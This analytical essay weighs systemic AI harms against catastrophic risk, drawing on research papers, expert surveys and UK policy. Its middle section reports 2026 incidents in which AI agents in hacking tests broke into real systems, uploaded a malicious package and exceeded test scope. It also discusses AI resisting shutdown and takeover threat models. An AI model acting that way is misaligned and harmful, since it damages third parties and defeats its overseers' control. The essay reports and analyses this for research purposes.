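The most ambitious claim is that AI companions will make people worse at human relationships. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that friendship requires people to tolerate misunderstandings and make up after quarrels. Someone who gets used to a companion that is always patient may find real friends harder to put up with. This is plausible, but the argument is mainly theoretical.

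One part of it has some support. Studies cited by Ifländer and colleagues found that people who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to resolve it. The studies measured what people were willing to do soon after a conversation, not whether their friendships suffered. If they do suffer, some of the harm will fall on friends and partners who never used the chatbot, and surveys of users would miss them.

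## Are systemic harms as serious as catastrophe?

So far, researchers have measured mostly modest harms to work and skills, and a society could probably recover from them. AI safety researchers who focus on catastrophe worry about disasters that could kill millions of people, or everyone. Critics such as Hazra and colleagues can't justify moving people or money from one problem to the other without some way to compare them.

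### Why many researchers put catastrophe first

The best-known defenders of this priority include the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces their reasoning and also cites Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to warn about AI. In a 2023 interview, Hinton distinguished his concerns from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

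The argument begins with Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. In his famous example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone who could interfere, without any malice.

Human extinction would do far more harm than any recession. About 8 billion people are alive, so even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Bostrom and Ord also count everything humanity might have achieved in later centuries, which makes the loss even larger.

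Extinction would also be permanent, whereas countries have recovered from depressions and governments have learned from them. Ord writes that an existential catastrophe is by its nature "the decisive moment of human history", because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

People therefore have to act before the disaster. If AI puts accountants out of work, a government can see the job losses in employment figures and then pay for retraining. Researchers trying to prevent an AI takeover have to succeed without ever having observed one, so the lack of past cases is a poor reason to wait.

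In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. People first have to survive the arrival of AI that is more capable than they are, and then have to keep control of the future while AI outperforms them at nearly everything. He considers the second phase very hard too, but people will face it only if they get through the first.

The weak point in this reasoning is the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If it were one in 100,000, the 80 million expected deaths would become 80,000. Even if the danger is large, a project meant to address it is justified only if it makes the danger smaller.

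### AI agents break out of their tests

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems several times, including in the attack on Hugging Face. These break-ins made it harder for critics to say, as they could for years, that the argument was only about imaginary systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

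Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. That suggests such incidents are rare, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

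In all these tests, developers had turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, and the task was to hack something. The incidents support Bostrom's claim that a system can do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, but they are weak evidence about whether AI could defeat a determined effort to stop it.

Reviews by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, bear more directly on the size of the danger. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because training or safeguards would prevent the harm. They called the report "far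 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. METR's later and better-informed *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

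If AI models' limited ability is the main protection against catastrophe, each more capable model weakens that protection. This is a strong reason to start studying now how to control AI. But more capable models could also replace more workers, so their growing ability doesn't settle how research on control ranks against work on systemic harms.

### How smaller harms could add up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh questions the assumption, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, that an existential catastrophe must come from one abrupt event. Hazra and colleagues borrow her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which a trigger eventually causes a collapse from which a weakened society can't recover.

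In her account, an AI system first causes a local disturbance, such as an error in automated trading. The disturbance spreads to other systems that depend on the one that failed. Feedback then makes the problem worse, for example if citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Eventually society becomes so fragile that a small shock causes a sudden change.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments monitor their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and mistrust hinders attempts to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to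 cooperate.

A simple calculation shows how slow harms could make a collapse more likely without causing it themselves. Suppose a society can cope with any shock below a certain size, and has a 0.1% chance each year of suffering a larger one. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such shock is about 5%. Now suppose that unemployment and mistrust leave the society less able to cope, so that the yearly chance of a shock it can't absorb rises to 0.4%. The chance over 50 years becomes 18%:

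$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 0.05 \qquad\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.004)^{50} \approx 0.18$$

These numbers are invented, but they show that preventing shocks and strengthening society can both protect against the same collapse. If better security halved the number of shocks, the 18% would fall to just under 10%.

The scenario is therefore a poor argument for putting systemic harms above catastrophic risks. A major cyberattack triggers it, and its background dangers include AI-designed biological weapons. AI companies already test their models for both risks.

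Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also showed that an interconnected world can be resilient. Most economies recovered within a few years, and international cooperation helped scientists develop vaccines quickly.

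Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and that governments should monitor different parts of society for early warning signs. She also calls for simulations to test her hypothesis, which describes a way smaller harms could combine but doesn't yet include an estimate of how likely this is.

### Losing influence without a collapse

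*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise without a sudden catastrophe. Hazra and colleagues cite the paper to argue that replacing workers could weaken people's control over society.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Unhappy people can strike, buy from someone else or refuse to cooperate. If AI could do all the work, institutions would depend less on people and might gradually stop serving them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it.

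Earlier machines moved people from one kind of work to another, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI could reduce the overall role of human labour, because it might do most cognitive tasks better than people. People with lower wages would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what those people want. AI systems could control more resources and make more of the decisions. In the extreme case, the economy might stop maintaining supply chains that people need to survive.

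Culture has so far depended on human minds to create and pass on ideas. This somewhat limits the spread of ideas that harm the people who hold them, since those people may do badly or change their minds. But AI can now write stories, make music and keep people company. If it produced most of what people read and watched, the material that spread most might be whatever best exploited human weaknesses.

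A government that relied on AI for its revenue and administration would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Political scientists have made a similar argument about oil-rich countries, where rulers can live off that revenue and have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an efficient state run largely by AI, in which people have little say. Its security forces could suppress a revolt without relying on soldiers who might change sides.

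Each loss of influence could make the others harder to reverse. For instance, voters might want the government to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby against such protections, and AI-generated media could change what voters wanted.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such an outcome as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. The shortage of experienced lawyers imagined earlier would not qualify, because the profession could train new ones. But people could lose their influence permanently while remaining numerous and well off.

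In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone argues that job losses could lead to people losing control. She says this would require AI to become better than people at most cognitive tasks, firms to automate a large majority of valuable work, and people to fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. In that case, a guaranteed income might not be enough, because people could have money to live on but no power.

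### Would owners, voters or protesters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economic case is unconvincing as stated because, although people may stop earning wages, some would still own capital that would bring them a large income.

Millidge replies in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* by comparing owners of capital to the feudal aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held almost all the capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance as industry grew. The comparison is imperfect because aristocrats mostly owned land, while the new wealth came from factories. Shareholders in AI companies would own a source of the new wealth.

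Most people would still be unprotected because, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges, only a small fraction would own this capital. Humanity might keep control in the sense that some humans were in charge, while everyone else lost their influence.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for AI agents to operate through a new kind of corporation, considers the worry that these corporations could come to control much of the economy. It argues that governments could redistribute wealth to people who lost their jobs, and that people would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI.

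Pensioners are some evidence for this view. Few of them work, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows how well democracy would work in a country that needed hardly anyone's labour.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for leaving out resistance. In their scenarios, feedback makes each problem worse, and society slides towards disaster with little opposition. History suggests people would fight back. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

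Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. For example, the EU has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Communist Party can control how quickly AI spreads in China. These differences make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

The 2026 American campaign to ban superintelligence supports Jedlička's point about resistance. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he doesn't claim that opposition will make AI safe. He thinks people's expectations of very advanced AI could cause serious conflict before it arrives.

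People might also adapt. A reader who replied to Whittlestone's essay points out that before there were cars, nobody knew almost everyone could learn to drive. With AI's help, people may do valuable things that nobody can imagine now. But the same reader worries that AI is changing too fast for people to adjust. So far, the gap in young workers' employment has widened by only a few percentage points a year, which leaves governments some time, though the pace could change.

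Gradual disempowerment would give people many more chances to respond than a sudden takeover would. It would be as serious as other existential catastrophes only if people missed those chances until no realistic remedy was left.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

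For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and again on the assumption that they made practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody took new measures:

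| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition to develop AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% even with practical measures. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation and the combined category of inequality and unemployment were each at 11%. The one-percentage-point gap is too small to matter here, so these experts seem to rate some systemic harms about the same as the risks that AI companies test for.

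That result depends heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. If ten million workers each lost $2,000 a year for five years, the total would be $100 billion. That would be a serious harm, but few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths. US government agencies have commonly valued preventing one death at around $10 million when assessing safety rules. By that measure, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold.

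An economic harm can therefore qualify as catastrophic much more easily than a deadly attack. The top level also has no upper limit, so it includes both a loss of just over $100 billion and the extinction of humanity. The study can't measure the difference between these outcomes, which is what people who put catastrophe first care about most. Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical measures, which is easier to understand if many experts had the less extreme outcomes in mind.

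Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks were causing more damage than that each year. But the scale could understate some systemic harms. Experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a gradual social change. Permanent authoritarian rule also counts as catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues suggest it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

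The percentages may be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although they used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts which three risks concerned them most, a question that did not depend on the severity scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, at 23.5%. The $100 billion threshold alone therefore does not explain the concern about concentrated power. Overreliance on AI, the category closest to deskilling, came eighth on this question but 20th for severity.

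The survey gives good reason to take concentrated power as seriously as some risks AI companies already test for. The evidence on inequality and unemployment is weaker, because financial losses alone could account for much of the 11% figure.

### When the ranking changes

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk is to reduce, so their results can't show where extra money would do the most good. The answer depends on how likely a harm is, how long it lasts and how much difference more work would make. In this invented example, the expected damage is the probability multiplied by the damage per year and the number of years:

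| | Sudden catastrophe | Systemic harm that people can reverse | Permanent systemic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Damage per year | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Years of damage counted | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected damage | 100 | 15 | 150 |
| Share of expected damage that another $10 million prevents | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected damage prevented | 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The permanent systemic harm has the largest expected damage, but the money does more good against the catastrophe because it prevents a larger share of the damage. If the catastrophe's probability were only 0.5%, the money would prevent 0.5 units of its expected damage, and the permanent systemic harm would come first. Even the reversible harm could come first if it had an unusually effective remedy, such as one that prevented 10% of its expected damage, or 1.5 units, for $10 million.

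People who put catastrophe first often want to count much more than a century of future damage. Counting 1,000 years would make both the catastrophe and the permanent systemic harm ten times as bad, so their order would stay the same. Only the reversible harm would become less serious by comparison. The loss of junior jobs is probably reversible, since firms can start hiring again. Gradual disempowerment would count as permanent, but its probability is likely much lower than 30%.

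## Is AI safety the right field to deal with these harms?

Someone could accept that lost junior jobs and concentrated power are serious harms and still think AI safety researchers are the wrong people to deal with them. Ministries, regulators and courts were handling unemployment, monopolies and discrimination long before the field existed, and they have legal powers that researchers lack.

### Leaving it to other bodies

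The British government took this view when it renamed its AI Safety Institute and left bias to other parts of the technology department. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that the institute would work alongside defence scientists and the national cybersecurity agency. That is a sensible use of specialists, because people who can test whether a model would help someone make nerve agents have no special insight into recruitment. But this division of labour works only if somebody deals with the remaining harms, and Kyle did not mention jobs, wages or skills in his letter.

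Britain has since filled part of that gap. In January 2026 the government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise when new policies are needed (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect and joined the unit's expert panel, warned that if firms cut junior and graduate jobs now, the country could run short of higher-level skills later, which is what happens in the imagined legal profession.

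In June the government moved the unit into the AI Economics Institute, a new research body run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department. The economist Simon Johnson chairs the institute, which copies the AI Security Institute's model, with outside specialists and the freedom to move quickly (AI Economics Institute, 2026). According to its prospectus, it plans to study wages, how income divides between workers and owners of capital, and whether AI is concentrating markets in fewer firms (AI Economics Institute, 2026). Hazra and colleagues want someone to study much the same topics.

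The institute studies these harms but has no power over policy, which it leaves to government departments. *Labour Market* (Fookes and Western, 2026), a written question and answer in Parliament, shows some of what one department was doing by 30 November. Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, asked how the Department for Work and Pensions was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. Andrew Western replied for the department that the government was monitoring the impact and had given the institute another £23 million. He also mentioned free AI training, new apprenticeships and a goal of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. He gave no figures for either kind of job and described no measure aimed at firms that stop hiring juniors.

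Competition authorities, data regulators and courts have stronger powers, but they can usually act only when a firm has broken a rule. They can stop a merger, punish unlawful profiling or compensate an author for copying. They can do little for a translator whose clients have switched to cheap, lawful software. Unions want to change some of the rules. *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, calls for changes to the law and to how employers listen to workers, who often know best where a new tool helps and where it makes mistakes.

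In Britain, then, other bodies are doing some of the work, though so far they mostly monitor and train.

### What a developer can and should decide

AI companies also have a reason to stay out of labour policy. A developer can block a request for a nerve agent recipe, but it cannot set a minimum wage, pay unemployment benefit or change how the state taxes labour, and perhaps it shouldn't try. If a company decided to protect illustrators but not call-centre staff, it would be choosing who gains and who loses for millions of people who never elected it, and it might favour whichever occupation complained loudest.

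However, developers already make choices that affect jobs. They decide whether a product helps a junior programmer or takes over the whole task, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most where users hand whole tasks to AI. Developers also have information that governments lack. As the AI Economics Institute points out, they can observe at scale who uses their tools, for which tasks and how this changes.

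Experts seem to agree that developers carry much of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI typically received a 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for most risks, while members of the public affected by AI usually scored 2 or 3.

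These ratings support a wider safety agenda less strongly than they appear to, because Saeri and colleagues used a single score for who is able to reduce a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets it happen. A developer might contribute a lot to a fall in wages but have very little power to reverse it. Experts also agreed most about developers' responsibility for malicious use and unsafe systems. When Saeri and colleagues discuss why inequality and concentrated power would persist, they assign the remedy to competition policy, labour protections and governance "rather than developer safety teams".

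They also warn that when many parties share responsibility, each can leave it to the others. A developer can say that unemployment is the government's problem, while ministers say that only the developer understands the technology. Competition makes this worse because it gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

The mandate objection is convincing when applied to decisions, but much less so when applied to information. A developer could measure how far its customers use a model to replace staff, and publish the results, without deciding which jobs should survive. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have partly moved towards this by promising, in a joint statement with the British government, to share insights into how people use AI. But the promise is general, and the only lab data the statement specifically mentions are data the labs have already published. One developer's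 records also give a partial picture. They might show that a bank's staff draft thousands of letters with the developer's model, but not that the bank has closed its trainee scheme.

### Why a threshold cannot catch a falling wage

A capability threshold is a rule that requires a developer to take a particular step if its model has a particular ability. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the developer might have to block requests for that help from anyone who isn't a verified specialist. Testers can look for this ability before release. If they find it, the block stops most of the dangerous uses and affects almost no one else.

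Testers can measure whether a model translates a contract as well as a professional, but they can't predict from the result what translators will earn. A trial by Britain's AI safety body, the AI Security Institute, has the same limit. For *AI and the future of work*, researchers gave 500 people common work tasks and randomly chose who could use a leading AI model from early 2025. Those with AI scored 25% more points on average and 61% more points per minute, but showed no significant gain on a task that involved planning and setting priorities. An employer could respond to such gains by cutting staff or by taking on more work at lower prices, and the researchers say they can't tell whether whole occupations will become much more productive.

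There is no obvious safeguard to build into the model against these harms. A filter can usually tell a request for help creating a virus from a request for help with homework, but it can't tell a translation that costs a professional her fee from one for a charity that could never have paid her. The words may be identical. The model's skill at translating both helps the client and harms the translator, so the only safeguard within the model would be to make it worse at translating.

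A rule could instead depend on jobs or wages themselves, but the figures are hard to interpret even years later. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) describes a study that found 3.9% fewer British job adverts in occupations where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. The drop became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but adverts were back to their original level after about 20 months. A rule that stopped new models at the first clear drop would have stopped them because of a temporary dip.

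Another analysis in the same assessment, by the consultancy McKinsey, points the other way. Between 2022 and 2025, adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations and by 21% in less exposed ones. On those figures, the exposed occupations had about 22% fewer adverts than if they had kept pace with the others:

$$1 - \frac{0.62}{0.79} \approx 0.22$$

A regulator relying on McKinsey's analysis might have halted new models when one relying on the other study would have let them through.

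The UK government concludes that none of this yet shows that AI caused the decline. Measures of exposure record whether AI could help with a job or do it, not whether firms use it that way. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024, which suggests that AI is responsible, but hospitality, where AI can do relatively little, accounted for 53% of all British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Even if AI were clearly the cause, a national fall in hiring wouldn't show which company's model to restrict.

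The government therefore plans to track six groups of indicators, including how many firms adopt AI, how early-career workers fare compared with experienced ones, and how wages change. Only one group covers what AI models can do, and for that the government will draw on the AI Security Institute's work. Safety tests can therefore give some warning of economic change without being used to decide whether a model is released.

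This objection applies to harms that depend on what employers and customers do with a model, but not to every systemic harm. For example, a developer could set a limit on how much more often a filter blocks text in one dialect than in another, or on how often a tutoring product gives pupils the answers.

### What should "AI safety" mean?

Some of the disagreement is about what the term "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a very broad definition, under which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. The paper explicitly includes economic harm and rejects two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

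The two philosophers ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be best, and don't claim that everyone already uses the term their way. They judge each meaning by whether it explains what unites the field's research and whether it helps to reduce harm. They argue that a definition based on catastrophe fails the first test, because much central safety research has no particular connection to catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. An engineering definition also fails that test, because it would leave out theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

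For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they would prevent, and the others exclude some projects in advance, either because the harm isn't catastrophic or because the method isn't engineering. They expect the first community to prevent more harm, because it never has to turn down a better project for a worse one. A critic might worry that this community would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would keep its priority only if it deserved it, and they suspect that it doesn't.

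That argument assumes people can rank such different projects reasonably well. Comparing a test for bioweapons with a study of wages is very hard, and a community that tried might spend its time arguing or follow whichever harm was in the news. A narrow purpose can protect important work from both, much as a fire service answers calls without weighing each one against the case for safer roads. The broad definition is more useful for deciding which research is relevant than for deciding what a particular team should do.

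It also has trouble with products that are safe but ruin a competing trade. Suppose a company releases a model that subtitles films accurately in 40 languages, and tests find no bias, privacy leak or dangerous ability. Studios save money, viewers can watch films they couldn't follow before, and most professional subtitlers lose their livelihoods.

If harm means any loss to anyone, then research on protecting the subtitlers is AI safety, but so is research on protecting companies that lose business to a successful AI product. A narrower definition would count only wrongful losses, which requires deciding whether the subtitlers had a right to the work. Courts have long been reluctant to find such a right. In an English case from 1410, schoolmasters in Gloucester had to cut their fees after a rival opened a school nearby, and the court gave them no compensation because fair competition was not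 a legal wrong.

The definition of AI safety can't settle whether it is the right field for these harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that safety research assumes an outcome is harmful and measurable, and that work questioning either assumption often lies outside the field. They could fairly answer that the subtitlers need help whether or not anyone wronged them. But on that view, an economist who tests a retraining scheme for subtitlers is an AI safety researcher, while a colleague who tests the same scheme for miners is not. The two economists can learn far more from each other than from someone who studies the inside of a neural network.

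The definition is broad, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini say it still excludes some work, because many questions about power, legitimacy and justice are not about reducing harm. This creates a problem for critics of the current agenda, whose objections are not always about harm. For example, a government might let an AI model decide who receives benefits. The model might make fewer mistakes than officials did, but citizens could no longer question its rules. Even if nobody became poorer, critics could object that nobody should hold that kind of power. The definition would include research on the harm done by concentrated power, but it might exclude a study of whether that power was legitimate.

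Another worry is that a broader definition would make AI safety partisan. Politicians of almost every party want to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, but they disagree about redistribution, copyright and trade unions. A safety institute that took a view on those subjects could lose its funding after the next election. Kyle defended the British institute's narrower focus partly by saying it matched what the public expects of such a body.

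The narrow meaning has its own political drawback, though. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. It can also shut out researchers who make AI systems more reliable but don't share the philosophies often associated with existential risk, such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They still regard existential risk as important, but they want a field with room for several motives. Their argument gives more direct support for including engineers who work on ordinary failures than for including wage policy, which would bring in new political disputes.

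### When "safe" reassures too much

Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argues in *AI safety* (2024) that safety is necessary but insufficient, and may do damage by giving harmful products a "veneer of safety".

Deepak P. gives the example of a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that turn out to be linked to her sex or race. The software hasn't crashed or been hacked. She would normally have to prove discrimination, but if the system gives no reason for its decision, she may have no evidence and may not even suspect discrimination. He argues that the safety debate concentrates on visible failures and does little to make companies reveal their data, the goals they give their systems or the reasons for each decision. A company could then call a system that sets gig workers' pay as low as the platform's profits require safe.

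His evidence that this is already happening is weak. It is largely technology executives' enthusiasm for AI safety and a change of wording around the EU AI Act, both of which have other explanations. But the risk of false reassurance is real, because customers may take "safe" to mean more than the tests covered. Possible remedies include testing for more harms and promising less. The British institute's new name helps with the second, because "security" suggests a narrower guarantee than "safety".

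### Topics, remits and money

People who say that AI safety should take systemic harms seriously may want safety researchers to change topics, safety bodies to widen their remits, or society to spend more on addressing these harms, whether or not the work is called AI safety. An argument for one of these may not support the others.

The case for switching to systemic harms is weak for most safety researchers. Someone who has spent years studying the inside of neural networks would be a beginner in labour economics, and economists have produced the best evidence on jobs without help from safety researchers. The case is stronger for the few safety researchers who already run experiments on people. A team that can measure whether a chatbot changes someone's beliefs could use similar methods to measure what that person can still do without the chatbot.

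Whether a safety body should widen its remit depends on what other institutions exist. In Britain, the AI Security Institute housed the Future of Work Unit's research arm before the government created a separate institute for the subject. The separate institute puts research on jobs closer to the Treasury and possibly to tax records, which a safety institute has little reason to hold. It also separates the research from the people who test models before release, so the two institutes will need to share what they know. A country without a second institute might find it quicker to widen its safety institute's remit.

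Most of these objections don't apply to the argument for spending more, since it doesn't depend on companies setting labour policy, using thresholds to predict wages or redefining a word. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. The same package included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for protection against biological threats. Even over five years, the research on jobs would cost £50 million, less than half the Security Institute's increase.

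That gap doesn't prove that research on jobs needs more money. Biology laboratories are expensive, while economists can often reuse records the state already collects, and governments also fund training and benefits from other budgets. The neglect of skills is clearer. Randomised trials have found that some people learn less when AI does the work, yet none of the priority questions in the AI Economics Institute's prospectus is about whether workers are losing abilities they already have. The government's training programmes teach people to use AI, which is a different skill from working without it.

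## What would a broader agenda contain?

AI companies could help prevent the loss of skills without waiting for a government, because they decide how an assistant responds when someone asks it for an answer. A tutoring assistant that gives hints, for example, may protect a pupil's maths skills. But companies can't control other harms, such as a translator losing clients, so a broader agenda also needs work from evaluators, governments and the rest of society.

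### Developers: assistants that make people think

Chalkidis and Søgaard want assistants to give "critical AI feedback", which means sometimes asking the user to check a fact, complete a step or clarify what they want, instead of always producing a finished answer. They tried a simple version by adding a paragraph of instructions to DeepSeek V3.2. When asked for a recipe, the model normally wrote a long answer. With the extra instructions, it first asked questions, which might prompt the user to check the fridge. Developers could go further and reward this behaviour in training.

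Three such conversations show that a model can behave this way, but not that anyone learns more from it. The best support comes from the Turkish school experiment, where hints prevented the loss in exam scores. But that chatbot relied on solutions from teachers, which a general assistant wouldn't have for most requests. A general assistant would also have to guess whether someone wants to learn or, like a nurse converting a drug dose during a shift, just needs the answer.

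Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that assistants should encourage people who rely on AI too much to stop. An assistant could recommend a break after a certain time or when it detects heavy reliance. The researchers expect addicted users to ignore this advice, as many smokers and gamblers ignore warnings, so they think hard limits are probably necessary too, especially for vulnerable groups such as teenagers who use AI heavily. Companies already cut off free users who reach a limit, though for financial reasons. Some models can end a conversation to protect their own possible welfare, and the researchers object that users have no similar protection. China's 2026 interim rules on humanlike AI services include limits on usage time, although their exact scope is unclear.

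The main objection to limiting the time people spend with an assistant is that companies would lose revenue. A company that sells advertising or bills by the amount of text loses money whenever someone stops early, while one that charges a flat monthly fee may save on computing, at least until the subscriber cancels. A company that acted alone would also lose its heaviest users to a rival, so a legal limit for all companies would probably work better than a voluntary one. But time is a crude measure of harm, because someone who uses an assistant for four hours a day might be a lonely teenager or a blind student who needs it to read textbooks aloud.

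### Developers: trials, usage data and "positive alignment"

To find out whether such features help, researchers would have to follow users for months. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) point out that current tests of whether AI helps people flourish mostly consist of single questions and answers. They want long-term studies that distinguish an assistant that helps people grow from one that makes them dependent. One of their measures is whether people who had the assistant's help with a task can later do it alone or supervise it expertly.

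When a company releases a feature in stages, it could run such a trial cheaply by choosing the first users at random and comparing them with the people still waiting. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people in each group, compared with 39,000 for the much smaller effect considered earlier. However, people in the waiting group could use a rival's assistant, which would make any harm or benefit look smaller. The company would also have a financial interest in the result, so outside researchers should choose the measures in advance and have the right to publish.

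Publishing usage data would be easier still, because companies already hold the records. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues suggest in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that companies could be required to report overall statistics on how people use their systems. The most useful figure for economists might be how often people in each occupation hand a whole task to AI. Anthropic's data on this have helped researchers link falling employment among young people to AI. Such data can also give early warning of other problems. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that posts about emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum almost six months before journalists covered the subject. But usage data give only a partial picture and could put users' privacy at risk.

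The most ambitious proposal for developers is positive alignment. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, define it as building AI that remains safe and actively supports human and ecological flourishing. They compare safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness for decades before paying much attention to what makes a life go well.

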